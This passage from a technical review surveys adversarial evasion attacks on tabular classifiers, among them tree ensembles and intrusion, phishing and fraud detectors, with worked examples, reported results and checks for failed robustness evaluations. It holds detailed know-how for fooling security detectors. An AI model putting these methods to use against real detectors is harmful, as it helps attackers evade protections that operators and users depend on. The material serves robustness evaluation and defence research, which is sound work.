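FENCE needs a hand-written update for each family, and CAPGD needs a written list of constraints. *CaFA* instead extracts rules from the training data. It uses denial constraints, which come from database research and forbid certain combinations of comparisons between two records. For example, if a training record's web address has 40 characters, a rule might forbid any record whose address has at most 40 characters and more than 40 digits.

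A program called FastADC finds the rules. It allows each rule to fail on up to 1% of the training data so that a few malformed records don't hide a useful pattern. Ben-Tov and colleagues then keep the 5,000 rules that rank highest for being short, well supported by the data and rarely violated.

TabPGD, which changes categorical features by whole categories, first finds a record that fools the model. If this record breaks a mined rule, a constraint solver looks for a valid one nearby. The solver holds most features fixed and frees the least constrained ones first. A binary search finds the smallest number of free features that gives a solution, up to half of all features. Changing fewer features makes it more likely that the model still misclassifies the result.

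This kind of late repair sometimes works well. In one test on phishing data, *CaFA* used looser rules found by Valiant's algorithm. Projection raised the share of records that were both misclassified and valid from 77.7% to 87.6% for TabPGD with its feature-reducing extension, and from 3.3% to 67.1% for plain PGD. The 67.1% is far higher than the 2 successes in 412 with FENCE's domain data, but the rules were much easier to satisfy. On the bank data, rules of this type caught only 7.9% of records that Ben-Tov and colleagues had deliberately made impossible.

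The denial constraints caught 75.1% of those records but also rejected 11.7% of genuine test records. Both errors distort a robustness figure, because a missing rule lets impossible records count as successful attacks and a false rule rejects attacks that would work in practice.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to make the changes on 11 real phishing sites, and up to about 55% of the altered sites evaded the detector. Projecting onto the mined rules worked no better than changing only a few features. The rules captured coarse relations, such as that an address can't have more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the percentages of different types of link on a page.

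Mining constraints becomes impractical as tables get wider, because FastADC's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible comparisons. To keep the time manageable, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each feature only with the same feature in another record. The experiments in *CaFA* used 10 to 13 features. With six comparison operators, 13 features give at most 78 comparisons between two records, while CTU's 756 features would give up to 4,536. Comparing only matching features also makes it hard to express a rule such as "the total equals the sum over the ports", which the solver would need many separate rules to approximate. Djilani and colleagues ruled out CaFA for the phishing, loan and intensive-care datasets, the widest of which has 186 features, because FastADC cannot handle so many constraints.

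CTU's constraints are already specified, so an attacker could skip mining them and use only the projection. The solver that failed on CTU in 2021 started from the output of plain PGD, which can change hundreds of columns at once. TabPGD's extension freezes as many features as it can before the solver starts, which would leave far fewer broken relations to repair.

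## Tree ensembles, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere

Unlike a neural network, which nearly always has some slope, even if tiny or misleading, a decision tree has none. It compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold and follows the results down to a leaf, which holds a number. Random forests average the leaf values of many trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. Boosted trees add the leaf values, with each new tree correcting errors left by earlier ones. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) describes both methods as prominent choices for tabular data, especially in health care and finance. Both also remain competitive with newer models. When Djilani and colleagues compared nine models, XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, recognised the largest share of positive cases on both the phishing and the intensive-care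 data.

Because each threshold applies to a single feature, the trees together divide the space of possible records into boxes, and every record in a box gets the same score. The score is therefore a step function that can jump only at the edges of the boxes. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Rescaling the gradient or switching to a logit loss doesn't help, because the score itself is flat within each box.

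The smallest example is one tree with one split at 0.50. Suppose that records with x below 0.50 score +1, which means malicious, and all others score −1. An attacker at x = 0.47 can try to estimate the slope by querying the model at two nearby points, a method called a finite difference:

$$\frac{f(0.4701) - f(0.47)}{0.0001} = \frac{1 - 1}{0.0001} = 0$$

Yet raising x by 0.04, to 0.51, flips the prediction. A finite difference over that step would have given −50. The sign is right, but the magnitude depends entirely on the step size. To change a tree's prediction, an attack has to make moves large enough to cross a threshold, whether or not it uses gradients.

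### Four attacks on a CatBoost detector

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, compared several such attacks on an intrusion detector. They built the detector with CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, to demonstrate AURORA, their open-source tool for testing robustness on tables. The detector used four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. Its accuracy was 99.3% on the 1,000 test records they attacked. They left out AURORA's Carlini–Wagner attack because it needs a gradient.

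The four remaining attacks only query the model. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient from finite differences. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both start from a record that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original, using only the predicted class. A2PM follows patterns in the data, here changing numbers by up to 20% and swapping whole categories. The table gives the detector's accuracy in percent, the typical distance that AURORA reports and the running time of the constrained run:

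| Attack | Accuracy, constrained | Distance | Accuracy, unconstrained | Distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 99.3 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Boundary Attack | 90.1 | 2.0 | 31.2 | 147.2 | 422 |
| HopSkipJump | 57.3 | 4.0 | 18.8 | 147.2 | 196 |
| A2PM | 11.3 | 2.05 | – | – | 0.17 |

ZOO never succeeded, with or without constraints. Silva and colleagues kept its default settings, and its standard probe is 0.0001, as in the one-split example. The protocol and the connection state are one-hot columns, where a tree's threshold normally lies between 0 and 1, so a probe that small never crosses it. It also misses the thresholds for raw byte counts, which normally fall between whole numbers. Only packet timing remains, and a probe would have to start almost exactly at a threshold to cross it. The reported distance of 0.0 fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because AURORA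 seems to measure distance only on successful attacks, and there were none.

The other distances suggest that the successful attacks worked by swapping categories. AURORA counts a swap of one category as a distance of 2, so a typical Boundary Attack success made one swap and a typical HopSkipJump success swapped both the protocol and the connection state, with hardly any change to the numbers. A2PM typically made one swap and a small numerical change. A swap moves a record across a threshold that ZOO's probes never reach.

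These accuracies are not directly comparable because the attacks did not share a perturbation budget. Each attack stopped by its own rule, and AURORA measured the distance afterwards. The constraints also applied at different stages. A2PM makes valid changes from the start, whereas AURORA ran Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump without constraints and then repaired their outputs by rounding the byte count and keeping only the largest entry for each category. The repair cut Boundary Attack's share of changed predictions from 68.8% to 9.4%, so the 90.1% accuracy under that attack reflects the repair as much as the detector.

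AURORA computes a robustness score from 0 to 100 by subtracting the average of three percentages from 100: the share of predictions that changed, the share of malicious records that an attack disguised as benign, and the relative loss of accuracy. The detector scored 65, which AURORA labels "robust", when each measure was averaged over all the attacks. It scored 13, or "not robust", when each measure used only the most effective attack. Including ZOO, which could hardly have worked, made the detector look more robust by raising its average score from about 54 to 65.

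The scores were even better, at 83 and 73, when Silva and colleagues used the unconstrained versions, although those attacks reduced accuracy more. HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain 0 or 1. AURORA discounts invalid and distant records, so most of HopSkipJump's successes hardly counted. Silva and colleagues give these scores as an example of how unsuitable attacks can lead a user to misjudge a model as robust.

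### Borrowing a slope from a neural network

An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the trees and follow the network's gradient instead. Suppose a network imitates the one-split tree with a smooth curve for the probability that a record is malicious:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{40(x - 0.5)}}$$

At x = 0.47, the imitation's probability is 0.77 and its slope is about −7.1. The attacker therefore raises x to lower the probability, and a step of 0.04 crosses the tree's real threshold. The imitation's gradient gives the correct direction even though its curve differs in shape from the tree's score.

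Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tried this on XGBoost with two intrusion-detection datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. They trained XGBoost on 2,000 records, then trained a network with two hidden layers to reproduce its probabilities, which requires querying XGBoost but not knowing its trees. The two models agreed on about 98% to 99% of unaltered records. They attacked the network with 50 steps of PGD with momentum, under a maximum-norm budget. As a control, they also changed each feature by a random amount within the same budget.

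On CIC-IDS2017, the gap between the attack and noise was largest at ε = 0.30, where the attack changed 38.5 percentage points more of XGBoost's predictions. On N-BaIoT, the largest gap was 52.0 points, at ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.50 on N-BaIoT, the attack changed 64.7% of predictions and noise changed 26.1%. XGBoost is therefore quite sensitive to noise, but following the borrowed gradient changes many more predictions. Some of the gap may exist because PGD makes larger changes, usually ending near the edge of the budget, while the random changes average only half of it.

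Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature and enforced no relations between them, so some of the altered records may describe impossible traffic. Djilani and colleagues enforced constraints. They ran CAA, which combines CAPGD with the genetic search MOEVA, on each of nine models and tested the altered records on the other eight. The nine were five neural networks, a random forest, XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Tabular foundation models are large transformers pretrained on synthetic tables. They take labelled rows from a new table as input and classify further rows without retraining. Neither TabPFNv2 nor TabICL accepts more than 500 features, so Djilani and colleagues couldn't include CTU.

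Each entry in the next table gives the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy when CAA attacked the model directly, and the lowest robust accuracy after a transfer from one of the five neural networks, with the source in brackets. As in the earlier experiments with CAA, all figures are percentages of the positive class:

| Target | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 / 27.5 / 6.5 (VIME) | 95.9 / 48.3 / 76.3 (RLN) | 49.3 / 11.0 / 11.9 (TabNet) |
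| XGBoost | 67.9 / 10.3 / 10.2 (VIME) | 97.4 / 16.3 / 46.6 (TabTransformer) | 80.4 / 35.7 / 60.8 (TabTransformer) |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.6 / 9.2 / 9.9 (VIME) | 97.0 / 25.4 / 63.0 (RLN) | 70.5 / 30.8 / 53.6 (TabNet) |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 10.1 / 8.8 (VIME) | 96.7 / 20.3 / 17.5 (RLN) | 75.5 / 30.5 / 56.4 (TabTransformer) |

CAPGD can't run on the forest or XGBoost, so the direct attack on those two is effectively MOEVA alone. On the loan data (LCLD), a gradient attack on a different model did more damage to the forest than this direct search. MOEVA left the forest with 27.5% accuracy, while records altered to fool VIME lowered it to 6.5%. Nearly all the changes that fooled VIME came from the gradient attack, since CAPGD alone had cut VIME's accuracy from 67.1% to 3.6%.

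Transfer is less reliable on the other tables. On the phishing data (URL), the best transfer left the forest at 76.3%, compared with 48.3% for the direct attack. Transfer also depends on the source model. Loans altered to fool STG left the forest at 55.4%, probably because CAA fools STG on relatively few loans, so most of the transferred records were unchanged. The foundation models are useful sources too. On the intensive-care data (WiDS), records altered to fool TabICL left XGBoost at 56.7%, lower than records altered to fool any of the five neural networks.

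### Solving for the nearest adversarial example

An attacker who can read the trees doesn't need any gradient. The trees divide all possible records into a finite number of boxes, so finding the nearest misclassified record is a finite problem. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs exactly.

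Adding a second split to the example tree can block an attack that changes one feature at a time and keeps only changes that lower the score. Records with x below 0.50 still score +1, but those with x at or above 0.50 now score +2 if y is below 0.30 and −2 otherwise. The record at x = 0.47, y = 0.20 scores +1. Raising y alone leaves its score unchanged, and raising x alone to 0.50 increases it to +2, so the attack keeps neither change and never reaches the −2 region, which requires both.

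The program has one variable for each split and one for each leaf. Let p₁ be 1 if x is below 0.50 and p₂ be 1 if y is below 0.30, with 0 otherwise. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be 1 for the leaf that the record reaches and 0 for the other two. The conditions are then

$$\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3 = 1, \qquad \ell_1 = p_1, \qquad \ell_2 \le p_2 \le 1 - \ell_3, \qquad \ell_1 + 2\ell_2 - 2\ell_3 < 0$$

The first three conditions keep the leaves consistent with the splits, and the last requires a negative score. Only ℓ₃ = 1 gives a negative score, and it forces p₁ and p₂ to be 0. The record must move to at least x = 0.50 and y = 0.30, changes of 0.03 and 0.10, so the nearest adversarial example is 0.10 away under the maximum norm. The solver has therefore proved that no adversarial example exists within a budget of 0.05.

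A real ensemble needs these variables for every tree, plus conditions that keep the splits consistent. For example, a value below 0.50 must also be below 0.60. The evaluator can add linear feature constraints. For a one-hot feature, one equation makes exactly one category active, which allows only whole swaps between categories. Non-linear rules, such as the repayment formula in the loan data, can't be added directly. A proof of robustness that ignores these rules is still valid, because if no record within the budget evades the model, no valid record does either. But an adversarial example found while ignoring the rules might break them.

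Exact attacks can be slow. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding any input to which a tree ensemble gives a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver handled ordinary forests and boosted trees trained to recognise handwritten digits. But after they hardened a 1,000-tree model by training it on adversarial examples, the solver was still running on one record after a day. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) lists three possible outcomes of an exact attack: an adversarial example, a proof that none exists, or a timeout. A timeout should not be counted as robustness because, like a failed gradient attack, it doesn't show that no adversarial example exists.

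### Faster searches through the leaves

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents a faster attack that omits the proof. The attack represents a record by the leaf it reaches in each tree. It starts from a misclassified record and repeatedly changes one leaf, choosing the change that brings the record closest to the original while the model still misclassifies it. It stops when no such change brings the record closer. Changing one leaf can alter several features at once, so the attack can make joint changes that a search through single features would miss. It also wastes no queries on moves within a box.

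The table compares this attack with the exact program and with HopSkipJump on ordinary boosted trees. Each entry gives the average distance to the adversarial example under the maximum norm, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and the average time per record:

| Dataset | Exact program | Leaf search | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.056 (0.08 s) | 0.059 (0.002 s) | 0.078 (0.07 s) |
| Web spam | 0.0008 (27.5 s) | 0.001 (0.05 s) | 0.023 (0.4 s) |
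| Forest cover | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.074 (0.2 s) |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.012 (0.2 s) |

The leaf search finds examples at most 25% further away than the true nearest ones on these four datasets. HopSkipJump does much worse on web spam, where its average distance is almost 30 times the true one. An evaluator who used only HopSkipJump there would greatly overestimate the model's robustness. The leaf search is still a heuristic, so it can't prove that no closer example exists. It was less accurate when Zhang and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits, where its distance was about twice the true one.

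Other work speeds up the search without giving up the guarantee. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples for the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. On two datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. Their method identifies these features, fixes the rest and removes every branch that the record can no longer reach. If this smaller problem has no solution, an adversarial example may still exist that changes a fixed feature, so the method then searches the full ensemble. On average, the method made two existing attacks 7.7 times faster.

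Ensemble size is still the main limit. Gerlach and colleagues ran the exact program on forests of 5 to 125 trees, with depths from 3 to 9. The solving time grew exponentially, or nearly so, with both the depth and the number of trees. In a second experiment, they verified eight kinds of tree ensemble, some trained to resist attacks. This took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and random forests took longer than boosted trees. These times are practical for an audit but may be too slow for developers who need to verify hundreds of versions while tuning a model.

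### Fragile trees and robust ones

A tree ensemble can be highly vulnerable even where its gradient is zero. On a dataset of online payments, Gerlach and colleagues' ordinary random forest had 77% accuracy. A gradient attack would have left its accuracy unchanged, but the exact program lowered it to 10% with a budget of only 0.00015. The accuracy of boosted trees fell from 76% to 3%. A forest trained with a robust method called Groot kept 76% of its 77%, so the vulnerability came from how the ordinary forest was fitted, not from the use of trees. On the census dataset Adult, even the ordinary forest lost only one percentage point, at a budget of 0.0033.

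The payment figures need some caution. Gerlach and colleagues chose the budget to flip about 10% of an earlier forest's correct predictions, but it flipped nearly 90% of this forest's, so the result evidently depends heavily on the individual model. They also coded categories as ordered numbers and describe no constraints between features, so some of the adversarial examples may not be possible payments.

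*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which attacks on trees failed because the trees really were robust. The targets were a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees, trained on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Attacks could change only the 42 of 82 features that someone sending the traffic controls. A SimBA-style search moved one feature at a time up or down by the full budget and kept the change if the score fell. After this search at ε = 0.5, the forest still detected 99.8% of the malicious records and XGBoost detected 99.3%.

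That search could have missed narrow boxes. If only values of x from 0.50 to 0.52 evade the detector, an attacker at 0.47 with a budget of 0.10 tries 0.37 and 0.57 and finds nothing. Zaro therefore added a search that reads the thresholds from the trees and tries values just below and above each one. At ε = 0.5, detection was still 99.3% for the forest and 99.2% for XGBoost. Changing features one at a time could also miss an evasion that requires changing several together, so Zaro also ran Kantchelian and colleagues' program, an exact search, which confirmed both models' scores.

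Nassiri and colleagues fooled XGBoost on traffic from the same source, but under quite different conditions. They trained on only 2,000 records, let the attack change all 75 features, measured distance on a different scale, and counted benign records that the model flagged after the attack as well as malicious records that it missed. Running the exact program on their XGBoost model, with the attacker limited to the same 42 features, would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the attacker's freedom.

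## How search attacks succeed, and where they fail

Search attacks need only a model's outputs, so the same attack can run on a random forest, a boosted ensemble or a neural network. MOEVA, the genetic algorithm that did best on CTU, keeps a population of changed versions of one record and improves them over many rounds, called generations.

### MOEVA, one generation at a time

MOEVA gives each candidate three scores, where lower is better: the model's predicted probability of the true class, the distance from the original record, and the total constraint violation, calculated with the same penalties as CPGD. The attack succeeds if any candidate has a probability below the model's threshold, a distance within the budget, and no constraint violations.

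The first population consists entirely of copies of the original record. Simonetto and colleagues found in 2021 that this worked better than random starting points, which they put down to the original already satisfying every constraint. In each generation, the attack then does the following:

1. It picks pairs of parents from the population.
2. It cuts both parents' rows at two points and swaps the stretch in between, so each child has some columns from each parent. This is crossover.
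3. It changes some of the child's features at random, which is mutation. It leaves immutable features alone and keeps the others within their ranges.
4. It queries the model about each child and computes the three scores.
5. It pools parents and children, keeps the best and discards the rest.

MOEVA compares candidates on three scores. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. MOEVA first keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on until it has enough survivors. If the last group has more candidates than there are places left, MOEVA uses reference points spread across the possible combinations of scores and selects candidates near the points with the fewest survivors, which keeps the population varied. By default, the attack runs for 100 generations, with 100 children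 and 200 survivors in each.

Suppose a botnet record has 2 packets and 3,000 bytes on one port, the most that 2 packets can carry at 1,500 bytes each. The detector flags records with a probability above 0.5. The scores might look like this:

| Candidate | Packets | Bytes | Probability | Distance | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3,000 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| First parent | 2 | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
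| Second parent | 3 | 3,000 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Child | 3 | 4,000 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0 |

The first parent evades the detector but is invalid, while the second is valid but detected. Neither dominates the other, so both can survive, and crossover can combine the byte count of one with the packet count of the other. The child is valid and evades the detector. CPGD's penalties can help it avoid records like the first parent, but MOEVA keeps the scores separate, so it needs no weights.

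MOEVA can also search where the gradient is zero, because it compares the model's outputs at separate records. A mutation can cross a tree's threshold or change a category in one step, without a series of small improvements leading up to it.

### When every candidate scores the same

MOEVA also fails when the model gives every candidate the same probability. The original record then dominates all the changed ones, because its distance and violation are both zero, and selection returns the population to its starting point.

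Over-confidence can cause this. When the toy detector's score is multiplied by 50, the flagged record has a logit of 20, and the probability rounds to 1 for logits above about 17. Lowering feature a by 0.01 reduces the logit to 18 but leaves the probability at exactly 1. Lowering it by 0.02 reduces the logit to 16 and the probability to just below 1, a drop that MOEVA can use. If the multiplier is 500 instead, a has to fall by about 0.09 before the probability changes, and the record evades the detector at 0.10, so the search gets almost no guidance before it succeeds. Ranking candidates by the logit would fix this for an evaluator who can read it.

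The CTU network that Simonetto and colleagues attacked in 2021 did give the search a signal. In a trial run of 100 generations, the predicted probability fell slowly but didn't reach the threshold, so they raised the limit to 1,000.

Other genetic attacks use a single score. *SAGE-5GC* (2026), which tests anomaly detectors for 5G core networks, varies only the features that an attacker can feasibly modify. The algorithm stops when a candidate evades the detector, indicated by a fitness of zero, or when it reaches its generation limit. *SAGE-5GC* also attacks the detectors with random changes to the same features, a useful baseline for judging how much the evolution adds.

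### Searching for the cheapest evasion

BF\*, the other search attack in the CTU experiments, treats evasion as a graph search. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) represent each possible record as a node and each permitted change as a weighted edge. They cut continuous features into bins to keep the graph finite. Starting with the original record, the search repeatedly takes the most promising record from a queue, checks whether the model misclassifies it and, if not, adds its neighbours to the queue.

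What counts as promising depends on the version:

- Uniform-cost search takes the record with the lowest cost so far.
- A\* adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far.
- Greedy search uses only the estimate.

The original toy detector uses the score 4a + 2b − 3, and the flagged record scores 0.4. In this example, the attacker can move either feature up or down in steps of 0.05, which cost $3 each for a and $1 each for b. A downward step lowers the score by 0.2 for a and 0.1 for b, so the attacker can evade the detector with two steps in a for $6 or four steps in b for $4. Uniform-cost search examines all nine records that cost less than $4, including some with higher scores than the original, before it reaches the $4 answer. A\* can use the fact that each dollar lowers the score by at most 0.1, so a record that scores 0.4 is at least $4 from evasion. With this estimate, it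 examines only four records before the answer.

Both methods are guaranteed to find the cheapest adversarial example in the graph if the queue has no size limit and the search runs to the end. A\* also needs an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost. The guarantee doesn't cover values between the bins. If a detector misses records only when a feature lies between 0.501 and 0.503, a grid with steps of 0.01 contains no such record.

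Kulynych and colleagues tested A\* on a logistic regression that detects Twitter bots, with most features divided into 20 bins. Evading it took an average of 2.2 feature changes, counting each move to the next bin as one change. A\* examined up to 32 times fewer records than uniform-cost search. Multiplying its estimate of the remaining cost by five made the search about a thousand times faster. The resulting example is then only guaranteed to have at most five times the lowest possible cost, but when the goal was just to flip the decision, every example found still had the lowest cost.

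For a linear model like this one, a single formula gives the estimate exactly. For a neural network, a safe estimate requires slow verification software. Kulynych and colleagues suggest dividing the model's score by the length of its gradient as a shortcut, but this can overestimate the cost and so lose the guarantee. It also makes the attack depend on the gradient again, and it divides by zero where the model's output is flat.

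Simonetto and colleagues ran BF\* in 2024 with 150 bins per numerical feature and at most 100 iterations. A run that reaches the iteration limit without finding an adversarial example does not prove that none exists, and the same is true of an exact attack that times out.

### Budgets in money

Edge costs can also represent what an attacker would pay. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that this matters more than geometric distance. Their example is a fraudulent payment of $200 from an Android phone. Switching to an iPhone has a price, but there is no clear way to say whether it is a "small" change. Costs can also differ by direction, since raising a value may be cheap and lowering it expensive, and the costs of changing several features add up.

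Kireev and colleagues also subtract the cost of an attack from what the attacker gains. On a second Twitter-bot dataset, their attack succeeded on 80% of accounts with a budget of $1,000, but on only 22% when each evasion had to earn back its cost. A robustness figure based on distance would not show this difference. One objection is that defenders rarely know an attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues reply that a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

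Their attack is a greedy version of best-first search that picks the change that moves the model's score most per dollar. It keeps only one record in the queue, so it isn't guaranteed to find the cheapest adversarial example. Even so, the median example it found cost no more than the cheapest possible one, although a few cost over 100 times as much. Keeping 10 or 100 records in the queue didn't noticeably raise the success rate.

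Against TabNet, the greedy search succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD with up to 1,000 steps. Kireev and colleagues had to adapt PGD to their cost model, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully like for like. Their payment data also suit a search unusually well, because the attacker can change only card type, email domain and device type, all of which are categorical. They avoided features that depend on each other, so these results are weak evidence of how a search would perform on a table with hundreds of linked columns.

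### Attacks that see only the label

Decision-based attacks, such as Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, start from a misclassified record and move it toward the original. They use only the predicted class, so zero gradients and saturated probabilities don't affect them.

Against the tree with one split at 0.50, an attacker starts with a malicious record at x = 0.47 and tries a large jump to 0.87, which the tree classifies as benign. The attacker then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the original record and the closest benign point found so far. The tree classifies 0.67, 0.57 and 0.52 as benign, and 0.495 as malicious. After these four queries, the attacker has an adversarial example at 0.52 and knows that the threshold lies between 0.495 and 0.52.

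With many features, the attacker also has to choose a direction. Boundary Attack tries random steps and keeps those that leave the record misclassified. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of nearby points. Neither was designed for tables, where a point between two valid records may be impossible, such as one halfway between a TCP record and a UDP record. Linear constraints are easier to satisfy, because any point on a straight line between two valid records satisfies them too. Simonetto and colleagues didn't try a decision-based attack, but one might work on CTU, because 326 of its 360 relations are linear by the 2021 count. The attacker would first need to find a valid starting record with the same immutable features.

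In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) adapt this approach to mixed tables. Their attack makes random changes of increasing size until the label flips, halves the distance as in the example, and then moves one feature at a time back towards its original value. It chooses features using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They report success rates above 95% for eight models on five datasets.

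These rates are hard to interpret because Kazoom and colleagues don't state a perturbation budget, and an attacker who can make unlimited changes can turn any record into one of another class. Two of the datasets describe tic-tac-toe boards and weights on a balance, where changing one square or one weight can change the correct class. The reported average of 3 to 10 iterations also doesn't appear to include the queries needed to compute SHAP values.

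Pattern-based attacks search even less. A2PM takes ranges and combinations of values from real data and keeps its changes to records within them. This made it far faster than HopSkipJump against the CatBoost detector. In that test, Silva and colleagues set the probability of changing each categorical feature to 0.8. But an attack limited to combinations found in real data can miss an evasion that relies on an unusual but valid one.

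### Queries, dimensions and tuning

Search is usually slower than following a gradient, and a longer search isn't always a better one. The table compares running times in seconds from the 2024 experiments, with robust accuracy in percent in brackets:

| Dataset and model | CAPGD | MOEVA | BF\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiDS, TabNet | 5 (10.2) | 77 (13.9) | 10,472 (73.1) |
| WiDS, RLN | 3 (61.8) | 52 (67.7) | 2,520 (77.0) |
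| URL, TabTransformer | 1 (10.9) | 75 (18.2) | 33 (93.2) |
| LCLD, STG | 3 (55.5) | 60 (55.4) | 191 (53.0) |
| CTU, TabNet | 7 (96.1) | 157 (0.0) | 816 (13.0) |

On WiDS, BF\* ran against TabNet for almost three hours and found far fewer adversarial examples than CAPGD did in five seconds. The size of the graph probably explains much of the running time. If all 186 features could change to any of 149 other bins, each record would have about 27,700 neighbours, and scoring them would take nearly three times as many queries as MOEVA uses in a full run. About 3.5 trillion records would differ from the original in exactly three features. BF\* also does not support relations between features, so some of its misclassified records may have been invalid.

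Each attack still succeeds on some records where the others fail. Across all four datasets and five models, MOEVA alone succeeded on 953 records, CAPGD alone on 477 and BF\* alone on 5. The 477 records where only CAPGD succeeded show directly that a search can fail even when a valid adversarial example exists within the budget.

More features also leave MOEVA with fewer queries for each one. It makes roughly 10,000 queries per record, or about 23 for each of the 432 features that an attacker can change in CTU. The malware dataset has over 24,000 columns, which leaves less than one query per feature. Success is still possible because a candidate can change several features at once, but the search can test only a tiny share of the combinations.

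The number of generations an attack needs also depends on the model. In 2021, MOEVA needed 12 generations to evade the undefended loan network on 84% of records. It needed 100 to reach the same rate after Simonetto and colleagues defended the network, either by retraining it on adversarial examples or by adding constraints. An evaluator who stopped after 12 generations would therefore overstate the benefit of both defences. Simonetto and colleagues originally described MOEVA as needing no parameter tuning, but in 2024 they listed population size, mutation rate and number of generations among the settings users must tune.

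In the 2024 tests, running the search for more generations lowered robust accuracy in only 4 of 20 cases, two of them on CTU. But a search may stop improving only because its population is stuck.

MOEVA's 2021 results on random forests show how ambiguous a failed search can be. With 1,000 generations on CTU, it evaded the neural network on every botnet row, but it evaded the forest on only 5.41%. Even ignoring constraints, it found records that the forest misclassified for just 7.62% of rows. An older attack on trees found misclassified records for 13.02%, but none were valid. On the malware dataset, MOEVA found a candidate that the forest misclassified and a valid candidate for every program, but it found a single candidate that met both conditions for only 39.3% of programs. Either the forests resist most valid changes or the search missed the right combinations. Kantchelian and colleagues'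 exact method could help settle this by proving some rows robust.

A failed search therefore proves no more about robustness than a failed gradient attack. The exception is a failed uniform-cost search that has examined every record in its graph within the attacker's budget. It proves that none of those records evades the model, but it doesn't cover values outside its grid.

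## Tests that separate a failed attack from a robust model

An attack's final count doesn't show why it failed, but its intermediate steps often do. The checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 collects ways to find faults in evaluations of image defences. They warned against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned part of this advice into six automatic checks, each with a fix:

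| Indicator | It triggers when | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or the software can't compute it | Use the logits, or approximate the component that has no derivative |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the input | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passes an adversarial example but returns a failure | Return the best input found |
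| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps, or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The output fools a substitute model but not the target | Include every part of the target in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no distance limit | Change the loss |

Before running the attack, the evaluator checks about ten inputs for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either would make the attack pointless. The evaluator runs the next three checks after the attack. If the attack still fails and the checks don't explain why, the evaluator removes the distance limit for another ten inputs.

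Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven image defences, with 100 inputs each. Researchers already knew that most of the original evaluations were wrong, but no one had previously broken deep neural rejection. The table gives robust accuracy in percent:

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Before fixes | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95 | 1 |
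| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions | 67 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions | 32 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48 | 0 |
| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | Steps too small | 77 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Steps too small | 75 | 3 |

None of the indicators triggered on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. They also didn't trigger on a linear detector of Android malware, where the attacker could add objects to an app but not remove them. The detector's accuracy was 58% when the attacker could add five objects and 0% when the attacker could add 25. A rule that allows only additions, like the one for connections in CTU, therefore doesn't by itself stop a gradient attack.

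Attacks on tabular data can also fail because of constraints between features, so the evaluator has to adapt these checks. The tests below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, and the evaluator should run them on rows where the attack failed.

### Gradients and the path of the attack

**Gradient size at the start.** The evaluator computes the gradient of the classification loss at the original record, without constraint penalties, and notes its largest absolute entry among the features that an attacker can change. The evaluator then does the same for the logit. If only the loss gradient is zero, the probability has saturated. If both are zero, the model is either locally flat, as a decision tree is, or ignores those features altogether, in which case it really is robust to attacks on them. Entries around 10⁻⁹ suggest a scaling problem, which rescaling the gradient may fix.

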